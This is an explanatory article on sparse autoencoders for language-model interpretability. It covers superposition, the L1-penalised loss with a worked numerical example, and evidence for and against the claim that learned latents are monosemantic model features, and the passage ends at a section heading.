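# L1-penalised sparse autoencoders and the claim that they find monosemantic features in language models

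## How a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a language model computes at one point while processing text, and rewrites it as a sum of a few fixed directions drawn from a set of thousands or millions. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A direction is monosemantic if it stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or strings of DNA. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) brought the method wide attention by reporting that the directions found in a small model were much more monosemantic than the model's neurons. Researchers have since disagreed about whether these directions are parts of the model or only a convenient description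 of it.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. A transformer carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back in, so the residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs so far. The model uses the final sum to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

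Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one token at a time. The MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

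An activation is the vector that a model computes at one place in its network for one token. The transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied had a single layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, so each token produced an MLP activation of 512 numbers.

Whether a single entry of an activation is worth interpreting depends on where the activation comes from. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, which are like the residual stream in this respect. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and undo it in the weights that read them, every number changes but the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the 37th number to mean anything in particular. The same change would affect the model's behaviour in an MLP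 layer, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change which values it sets to zero. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons a "privileged basis". Training somewhat favours lining concepts up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it polysemantic. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. A researcher who sees it fire cannot tell which of the four is present, and its effect on the model's prediction is a compromise among all four.

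The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. A *feature*, in this sense, is such a direction together with the concept it carries. If the features have directions $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_m$ and are present in a text with strengths $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the activation is their weighted sum:

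$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings older than transformers. In some of them, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

It is still unknown how many of a model's features are directions in its activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute. Whether features appear to be directions also depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a feature. In a model trained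 on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers applied to the activations were only 62 to 75% accurate at predicting whether a stone was black or white, but 99% accurate at predicting whether it was "mine" or "yours".

Under the superposition hypothesis, a model also has many more features than its activations have dimensions. This is possible if the features' directions are only nearly perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference. When one feature is present, any feature whose direction is less than 90 degrees from its own seems slightly present as well.

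Elhage and colleagues showed that storing more features than there are dimensions can be worth the resulting interference when each feature is rarely present. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

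The pentagon shows why it matters that features are usually absent. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two features. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the same procedure returns zero for both of them and 0.31 for the feature between them, which is absent. Superposition is useful only if such collisions are rare, and they plausibly are in language, because most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King or HTTP.

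Superposition would make polysemantic neurons inevitable, because 512 neurons are too few for each of several thousand features to have its own. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that features can be exactly perpendicular to each other and still sit at an angle to the neurons. If two such features are at 45 degrees to two neurons, each feature will affect both neurons, even though there are as many neurons as features.

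### Recovering many features from few numbers

If a model does store thousands of features in 512 numbers, recovering them means solving for more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many combinations of features would add up to the same activation. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics developed for cameras and medical scanners, shows that the problem can be solved when most of the unknowns are zero. The method takes the combination that fits and has the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Minimising this sum tends to push most entries to exactly zero. *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (Candès and Wakin, 2008) gives the example of a one-megapixel picture that has only 25,000 nonzero coefficients in a suitable code. The method reconstructed it perfectly from 96,000 measurements, in line with a rule of thumb of about four measurements per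 nonzero coefficient. The measurements also have to be "incoherent", which means that each one mixes many components instead of lining up with one of them.

Recovering features in this way takes a search, whereas a single neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and apply its nonlinearity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many more dimensions are needed when features must be read linearly. Let $m$ be the number of features and $k$ the largest number present at once. About $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if any method of reading is allowed. If each feature has to be read as a plain weighted sum, about $k^2 \log m$ are enough, and no scheme can use far fewer. Doubling the number of features present at once therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed when any method is allowed and quadruples them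 under linear reading. Either way, the number of storable features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is good theoretical support for superposition being possible. It does not show that large language models rely on superposition, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes as a hypothesis for these models.

### Why training superposition away did not work

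Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time trying to train models without superposition, which would have been the cleanest remedy. They trained models under such strong pressure towards sparsity that, at the extreme, only one neuron was active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, each equally likely and each followed by its own token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Without the neuron, the model would give each of the four tokens a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ each time.

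Let the neuron fire on A alone. A quarter of the time the model is certain and right, and loses nothing. In the remaining three quarters it has three tokens to choose from and loses $\ln 3$. The average is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

Let the neuron fire on both A and B instead. Now the model always has the choice narrowed to two tokens, A or B when the neuron is on and C or D when it is off, and the average loss is

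$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The neuron that serves two unrelated features gives the lower loss, so training will favour it. This would happen even if features did not share directions, because the loss function rewards partial information about every feature more than clear information about one. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture would not yield fully monosemantic language models. They add that a network trained on mean squared error does not necessarily favour such neurons, since the two arrangements can give equal loss. An autoencoder trains on squared error, which is one reason to use it as a second network to look for features in a model that has already been trained.

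### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

In compressed sensing, the engineer designed the measurements and knows the directions, so only the strengths have to be found. A researcher studying a language model has to infer both the directions and the strengths from a large sample of activations, a task called dictionary learning.

The method comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to represent each small patch of a nature photograph as a sum of a few components. They minimised the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for spreading activity over many components. They tried three penalties, one of which was the absolute value, and all three produced similar components. These were small oriented edges and bars, much like the patterns that cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond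 to. They also allowed the code to be overcomplete, with more components than the input has dimensions. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the idea to BERT, a 12-layer transformer, and found, among other things, a component for the word "left" used as a verb.

Yun and colleagues had to run an iterative solver to find the strengths for each activation. After *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried a method that needed less computation, a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty, in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They made artificial activations from directions they had chosen, and the autoencoder recovered those directions, to their mild surprise. When the penalty was too weak, however, it reconstructed the data well but missed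 the true directions. Results on a small language model were harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues used the same design in 2023, and so did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

The version below is the one that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of Anthropic's. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $D$ numbers. The autoencoder has $F$ hidden units, usually far more than $D$. The *encoder* computes a value for each of them:

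$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of $D$ weights and $b_i$ a single number, the bias, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. The *decoder* then builds an approximate copy of the activation. It multiplies each value by that unit's own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds everything up, along with a constant vector $\mathbf{c}$:

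$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions so as to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The squared distance between the activation and its copy penalises inaccurate copies. The sum of the units' values is the L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. It needs no absolute-value signs because ReLU keeps every value at zero or above. Ideally, the penalty would count the active units, but that count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty is a smooth substitute, though it has side effects.

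Anthropic's papers call the hidden units "features". *Latent* is more cautious, because it leaves open whether the unit matches anything the model itself uses to represent a concept. The directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ form the dictionary, and the average number of latents active on a token is called L0. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Templeton and colleagues went up to about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on the average token. The number of latents, or dictionary width, is a choice made in training and should not be read as a count of the features a model has, a distinction made in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

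### A worked example

In a small example, the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, the autoencoder has three latents, the constant vector is zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.4.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Bias | Sum before ReLU | Value | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −3 + 4 − 1 = 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −2.2 | 3 + 4 − 2.2 = 4.8 | 4.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |

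Only latent 3 is active. The decoder multiplies latent 3's direction by 4.8 and returns (2.88, 3.84), which misses the target by 0.12 and 0.16. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, so the loss is 1.96.

Latents 1 and 2 at values 3 and 4 would reproduce the same activation exactly, with a penalty of 0.4 × (3 + 4) = 2.8. Latent 3 at value 5 would also reproduce it exactly, with a penalty of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The loss is therefore lower with latent 3 alone than with latents 1 and 2, and it is lower still when latent 3's value is slightly below 5.

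The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, the length of the decoder direction, has made no difference so far because all three directions have length 1. Without it, training could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. For example, it could divide the encoder weights and bias of latent 3 by ten and stretch its decoder direction to (6, 8). The latent's value would drop to 0.48 and the reconstruction would still be (2.88, 3.84), but the penalty would fall from 1.92 to 0.192. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero. With the factor included, the latent's term is 0.48 × 10 = 4.8, the same as before the rescaling. Bricken and colleagues prevented this rescaling by holding every decoder direction at length 1.

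In the table, a latent's encoder weights differ from its decoder direction, as they do in practice. The encoder weights have to detect something while ignoring its near neighbours, whereas the decoder direction has to reproduce it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two (1 would mean the same direction). The mathematics of Garg and colleagues allows for this difference. Linear reading requires the weights that detect one feature to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that represent the others, but the representing directions may overlap a good deal with each other.

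### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose latent 3 is active on legal contracts and on nothing else. The statement that the autoencoder has found the model's "legal contract" feature contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the latent has a readable meaning: the texts on which it is active have something in common that a person can put into words. A person or a language model can check this by reading a collection of texts. When a language model does it, it is given the written label and has to predict where the latent will be active, and its accuracy is the automated interpretability score. This procedure does not test what the model being studied does with the activation afterwards. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that because an autoencoder is trained only on activations, its latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text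 that play no part in the network's function.

Another claim is that the latent is one of the model's own units, a direction that later layers use as a single variable. A low loss cannot establish this, as the example shows. If the model had two separate features, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), that tended to occur together in contracts at strengths 3 and 4, the autoencoder would still do better with a single latent along (0.6, 0.8), because its L1 penalty would be proportional to 5 rather than 3 + 4 = 7. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic on whether models are composed of features in any fundamental sense, though they leaned towards thinking so because similar latents appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any property that humans can understand, but rejected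 this because a model might use a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They instead defined features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. On their definition, a unit of the model may well have no meaning that humans can understand.

The remaining claim is that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in the way one would expect from the label. Researchers test this by *ablation*, setting the latent to zero while the model runs and measuring how the model's predictions change, or by *steering* (also called clamping), forcing the latent to a chosen value to change what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues check specificity (whether the concept is present when the latent is active) separately from influence on behaviour. They also warn against reading too much into the existence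 of latents for deception, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

Successful steering also doesn't show whether a direction is one feature or a combination of several. In the example, adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) to an activation is the same as adding 0.6 of (1, 0) and 0.8 of (0, 1). The model would write the same contract-like text whether it had one feature for contracts or two features that are usually active together.

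## The case that the latents are monosemantic

The claim about readable meanings has the most evidence of the three, and its proponents usually state it as a comparison. Bricken and colleagues say their most important claim is that the latents are "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". They do not think the latents are completely monosemantic, and they suspect that some weak activations correspond to unrelated meanings.

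The claim depends on specificity and on a second quantity, sensitivity, which is how often a latent is active when the concept in its label is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{latent active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent active} \mid \text{concept})$$

Machine-learning researchers usually call specificity "precision" and sensitivity "recall". In medical testing, "specificity" means something else. A latent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a latent that was active only on a single Arabic word would have perfect specificity for Arabic script but almost no sensitivity to it. Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on specificity, because a latent that is active only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way.

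### A latent for Arabic script

*Towards Monosemanticity* mostly analyses a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron in the model's MLP layer. Measuring specificity requires knowing which tokens belong to a context, so the paper starts with contexts that a short program can recognise. Arabic script is one of these, because Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, gives Arabic letters their own blocks of numbers.

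The program scores a string $s$ by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally. By Bayes' rule, this can be written in two ways:

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

About 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so a string of only Arabic letters scores roughly $\ln(1/0.0013) \approx 6.6$. If the string contains any other character, the program sets $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to one in ten billion, and the score drops to about −16.

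Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, about 620 times its share of the text. This percentage rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. The program counts punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts as non-Arabic, so some of the remaining 2% may be full stops in Arabic sentences.

The Arabic-script latent's sensitivity is less impressive. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different latent was active on exactly those five. Some Arabic letters are split into two tokens, and the latent is active only on the second, while a third latent is active on the first. It is therefore more accurate to call it one of several latents for Arabic script.

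Bricken and colleagues measured specificity and sensitivity together by correlating the latent's activation with the program's score over 40 million tokens, and found a correlation of 0.74. If both signals were either on or off, the correlation for a rare context would be roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough guide because the real signals vary in strength.

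"Towards Monosemanticity" also checks that the Arabic-script latent does not simply copy a single neuron. Among the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron, Arabic appears for only one neuron, in a single text. The latent's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have an absolute weight of at least 0.1. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. A researcher who studied this model neuron by neuron would probably never have noticed that the model represents Arabic script as a category.

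Bricken and colleagues tested three other latents the same way. For DNA sequences, the correlation with the program was 0.8, and most of the disagreements were the program's mistakes. For example, it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. For Hebrew, the correlation was 0.55. For base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, it was only 0.38. They attribute this mostly to the program being too broad, as it also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent.

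These four latents show that highly specific latents exist. They provide little evidence about the other 4,092, because Bricken and colleagues picked them for being easy to check. A latent for text about fantasy games, for example, is harder to check because no short program can recognise such text.

### Scoring latents at random

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, assessed typical latents by scoring a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The set excluded 168 latents that were never active on 100 million tokens and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues say almost none of the extremely rare latents are interpretable and regard them as an artefact of training.

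Earlier researchers had mostly judged neurons by the texts that activate them most strongly, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on Korean text, 6 on HTTP requests and 3 on academic citations. Its top 20 examples will all be Korean, and a researcher who reads only those will label it a Korean neuron. The HTTP requests and citations appear only at lower activations, where most of the neuron's activity may be.

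Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. For each unit, Jermyn formed one hypothesis about what it stood for, then scored every interval against that hypothesis. The score was out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it, 3 for how specific it was, and 3 for whether the tokens that the unit makes more likely also fitted it.

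He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents but 0 for neurons, which means that he could not even form a hypothesis about what the typical neuron stood for.

One person's taste is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. But there was only one annotator, he had helped write the rubric, and he may have been able to guess which units were latents, since neurons are active on far more tokens. Bricken and colleagues still trusted human judgement more than any other measure they had.

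Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale using Anthropic's model Claude. They gave Claude 49 examples of a unit's activity, had it write a label, and then had it use the label to predict the unit's activity on about 60 new snippets of text. Its predictions were considerably better for latents than for neurons. However, about half of the new snippets came from the unit's active range. When they reweighted the snippets to resemble ordinary text, many latents' scores fell close to zero.

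The drop occurs largely because the latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 10,000, and a reader using its label spots every such token but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 10,000 tokens, the reader will flag about 101, only one of them correctly. A label can therefore describe a latent's active tokens well and still be far too imprecise to find them in a large body of text.

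Another test used the latents' effects on the model's output, which were not part of the autoencoder's training data. Each latent raises the model's scores for some next tokens and lowers them for others, and in a one-layer model these effects can be read almost directly from the weights. Claude was given a latent's label and a list of tokens, half chosen at random and half from those the latent makes more likely, and had to say which could plausibly come next. It averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels therefore give some information about how a latent affects the output, as well as when it is active.

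Nanda, whose replication appears alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, also found that a significant fraction of latents were interpretable. But more than half of his latents fell in a cluster active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all the latents in this cluster had nearly the same encoder weights, and he could not work out what they responded to. The proportion of interpretable latents can evidently vary a great deal between training runs.

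### Models with several layers

A one-layer model is an easy case because its latents act almost directly on the output. Cunningham and colleagues studied models with more layers, mainly Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public language models. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream and used the same weights for each latent's encoder and decoder directions. They trained each autoencoder on between 5 and 50 million activations, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion.

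Cunningham and colleagues compared the latents with neurons, random directions, and directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). This choice of baselines is the most useful part of their work, because beating neurons shows only that latents are better than a poor starting point. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions whose values are as far as possible from a bell curve, which tends to separate mixed signals.

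They scored 150 directions of each kind with a method that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. GPT-4 read five passages on which a direction was strongly active and wrote a label for it. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the direction's activity on ten other passages, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

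In the early layers the latents scored far better than all the alternatives, but by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that later latents are harder to label because they are best explained by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

Individual latents could score low even where the average was well ahead. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The one that scored 0.55 had a plausible label, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". The label for the one that scored −0.11, about actions performed by a subject or object, did not help predict when the latent was active. When GPT-3.5 had to predict activity on random passages only, all the scores dropped considerably, though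 the latents stayed ahead, especially in early layers. Some of that drop comes from small samples, since a few random passages rarely contain a strong activation.

Dictionary size made little difference to the scores. Even when a dictionary had fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions, its latents were about as readable as those of larger dictionaries, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Readable latents are therefore weak evidence for superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

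The method had mixed success on MLP layers. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but in the middle and later layers so many were dead that there were sometimes fewer live latents than neurons.

One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined responds to apostrophes. Its strongest activations are nearly all on apostrophes, and its weaker ones include other punctuation. But it is inactive on many apostrophes, so "apostrophes" correctly describes what activates it but poorly predicts when it will be active. Other latents respond to the apostrophes in "they'll" and "don't". Removing the first latent mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token, so it seems to represent the apostrophe in words like "let's".

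### Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 it was still unclear whether the method would work on large models. Training the autoencoders might take too much compute, or large models might work differently. Templeton and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. They chose the residual stream halfway through the model because it is smaller than an MLP layer, and so takes less compute to work with, and because they expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. They also chose it because a large model may spread one feature over several layers, and the residual stream, as the sum of the outputs so far, should combine the pieces.

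*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, whose reconstructions each accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, meaning inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working latents. A latent for something that comes up once in a billion tokens would probably also have counted as dead.

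A short program cannot recognise most of the concepts in such a model, so Templeton and colleagues used another language model as the judge. Claude 3 Opus read about 1,000 activations of each latent along with its label and scored each from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the text |
| 1 | The label is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
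| 2 | The label is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text that activated a latent matched the latent's label. It tested four latents with straightforward meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For all four, Opus rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the label. The transport latent covers trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, so one meaning can be quite broad.

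Templeton and colleagues chose these four because they were easy to score, just as Bricken and colleagues had chosen Arabic and DNA. For a fairer sample, they took 100 random latents from the smallest dictionary and 100 random neurons. Opus wrote a label for each and predicted its activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents, which also scored higher than the neurons on the scale from 0 to 3.

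The latents were also not copies of neurons in earlier layers. Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the latents they checked had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in a preceding layer. They also read examples for the best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning to the latents.

### Responses across languages, images and code

Latents could get these scores by tracking particular words, but some latents in Sonnet respond to the same thing in very different forms. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent for each sentence. These sentences share hardly any tokens, so the latent has to depend on something that the model computes from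 them.

The bridge latent is also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Sonnet also accepts images, and its activations on them are very unlike the autoencoder's training data, so the result is hard to explain as a quirk of that data. However, the researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the examples show that such responses occur but not how reliable they are.

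Templeton and colleagues tried hardest to disprove their interpretation of a latent that seemed to respond to mistakes in code. It was active on a Python function that contained the typo "rihgt" for "right". They tested it on other text to rule out the simplest explanations, that it detected Python errors or misspellings. The latent was also active on the same typo in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in walking directions in English, so it was not a general detector of misspellings. It was also active on code with no spelling mistakes, such as a division by zero or a call to a function with invalid input.

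*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, in ordinary text from the dataset, one latent was active on array overflows, writes to null pointers, and programs that assert that 1 equals 2. The paper concludes that this latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, and adds that there are probably many other latents for particular kinds of error.

A latent for addition passed a similar test. It is active on the name of a function that adds two numbers and inactive when the same name belongs to a function that multiplies them. If one function merely calls another, the latent is active only if the function being called does addition. No rule about which words are present would give that result, since the same line can activate the latent in one program and not in the other.

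Experiments like these are better evidence than a list of top examples, because the researchers wrote new texts on which a wrong label would have failed. These experiments also take a lot of work for each latent. The belief that Sonnet's latents are largely monosemantic rests on a few such case studies and on 100 random latents that did better than neurons. Neither is an estimate of how many of the millions of latents have a single meaning.

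Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity training minimises, a mixture of reconstruction error and sparsity, is only a stand-in for interpretability, and that they do not know the right balance between the two. In the abstract of the version posted to arXiv in May 2026, they write that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". Their activation tests cannot provide that evaluation because they leave out what later layers do with a latent.

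### Weak activations

All three groups found that latents become less specific as their activation gets weaker. At its weakest activations, the Arabic latent is active on three non-Arabic tokens for every Arabic one. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds weakly to other bridges and to tourist sights in San Francisco. The transport latent responds weakly to instructions about which holes to put a part through.

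The possible explanations differ in how much they weaken the claim. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may use activation strength to represent confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. It would then make sense for a bridge latent to respond weakly to Alcatraz. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations.

A less favourable possibility is that the autoencoder failed to separate one feature from its neighbours. Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent at a slight angle to the right direction would behave inconsistently in exactly this part of its range. If its encoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated feature, that feature would add 1 to the latent's reading whenever present at strength 10.

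Both groups argue that weak activations matter less because they have less effect on the model. The argument is good for a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on next-token scores is nearly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues concede that they have no fully rigorous version of it for larger models. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, which suggests that many weak activations are noise.

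In practice, "active" therefore needs a threshold. Someone who used the Arabic latent to detect Arabic and counted every value above zero as a detection would be wrong about most values near the bottom of its range but right about nearly all values above 5.

### Sensitivity

High specificity is little help in working out what it means when a latent is inactive. If a latent for harmful requests is active on only some of them, a request may be harmful even when the latent is inactive. Templeton and colleagues say sensitivity was harder to measure. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and a latent may stand for something narrower than its label. Their basic check, the test with Wikipedia sentences, covered one latent.

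Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of thousands of latents without writing labels, so a latent could not score low merely because someone had described it too broadly. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent was active and asked for ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it is active.

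The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The autoencoder used JumpReLU, a later design that gives each latent an adjustable threshold. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a high interpretability score is not a reliable sign that a latent responds to most examples of its concept.

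To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a readable latent with real examples of its activity, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent. In most of these cases, then, the latent failed to activate on text that people would count as another example of the same thing.

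The measured figures probably make the dictionary's latents look more monosemantic than they are, because Tian and colleagues kept only latents that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and stayed active when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens around the token that activated them. This filter removed 79% of the latents they sampled from dictionaries of this size, including the rare ones and those that depend on a longer context.

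Average sensitivity also fell with dictionary size, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Sensitivity was higher when more latents were active at once, so enforcing sparsity seems to make individual latents less reliable. The decline with size appeared in all seven kinds of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Plain ReLU autoencoders, the type used in the papers of 2023 and 2024, had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma and were among the lowest on Pythia, but the results were too noisy to rank the designs firmly.

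## The case that the latents are not the model's own units

A latent can have a single readable meaning without being a variable that the model uses. The main reason to doubt that latents are the model's own units is that different autoencoders learn different latents. If a model had one true set of features and dictionary learning found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations would learn the same directions, whatever random weights they started from. A larger dictionary would keep everything in a smaller one and add features the smaller one had no room for. In practice, the agreement is partial, and its extent depends on the type of autoencoder and on how researchers measure it.

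Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were unlimited in size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that such a set would have to be unique, complete and made up of atomic features, which cannot be broken into smaller ones. They call units with these properties "canonical".

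### When a decomposition is unique

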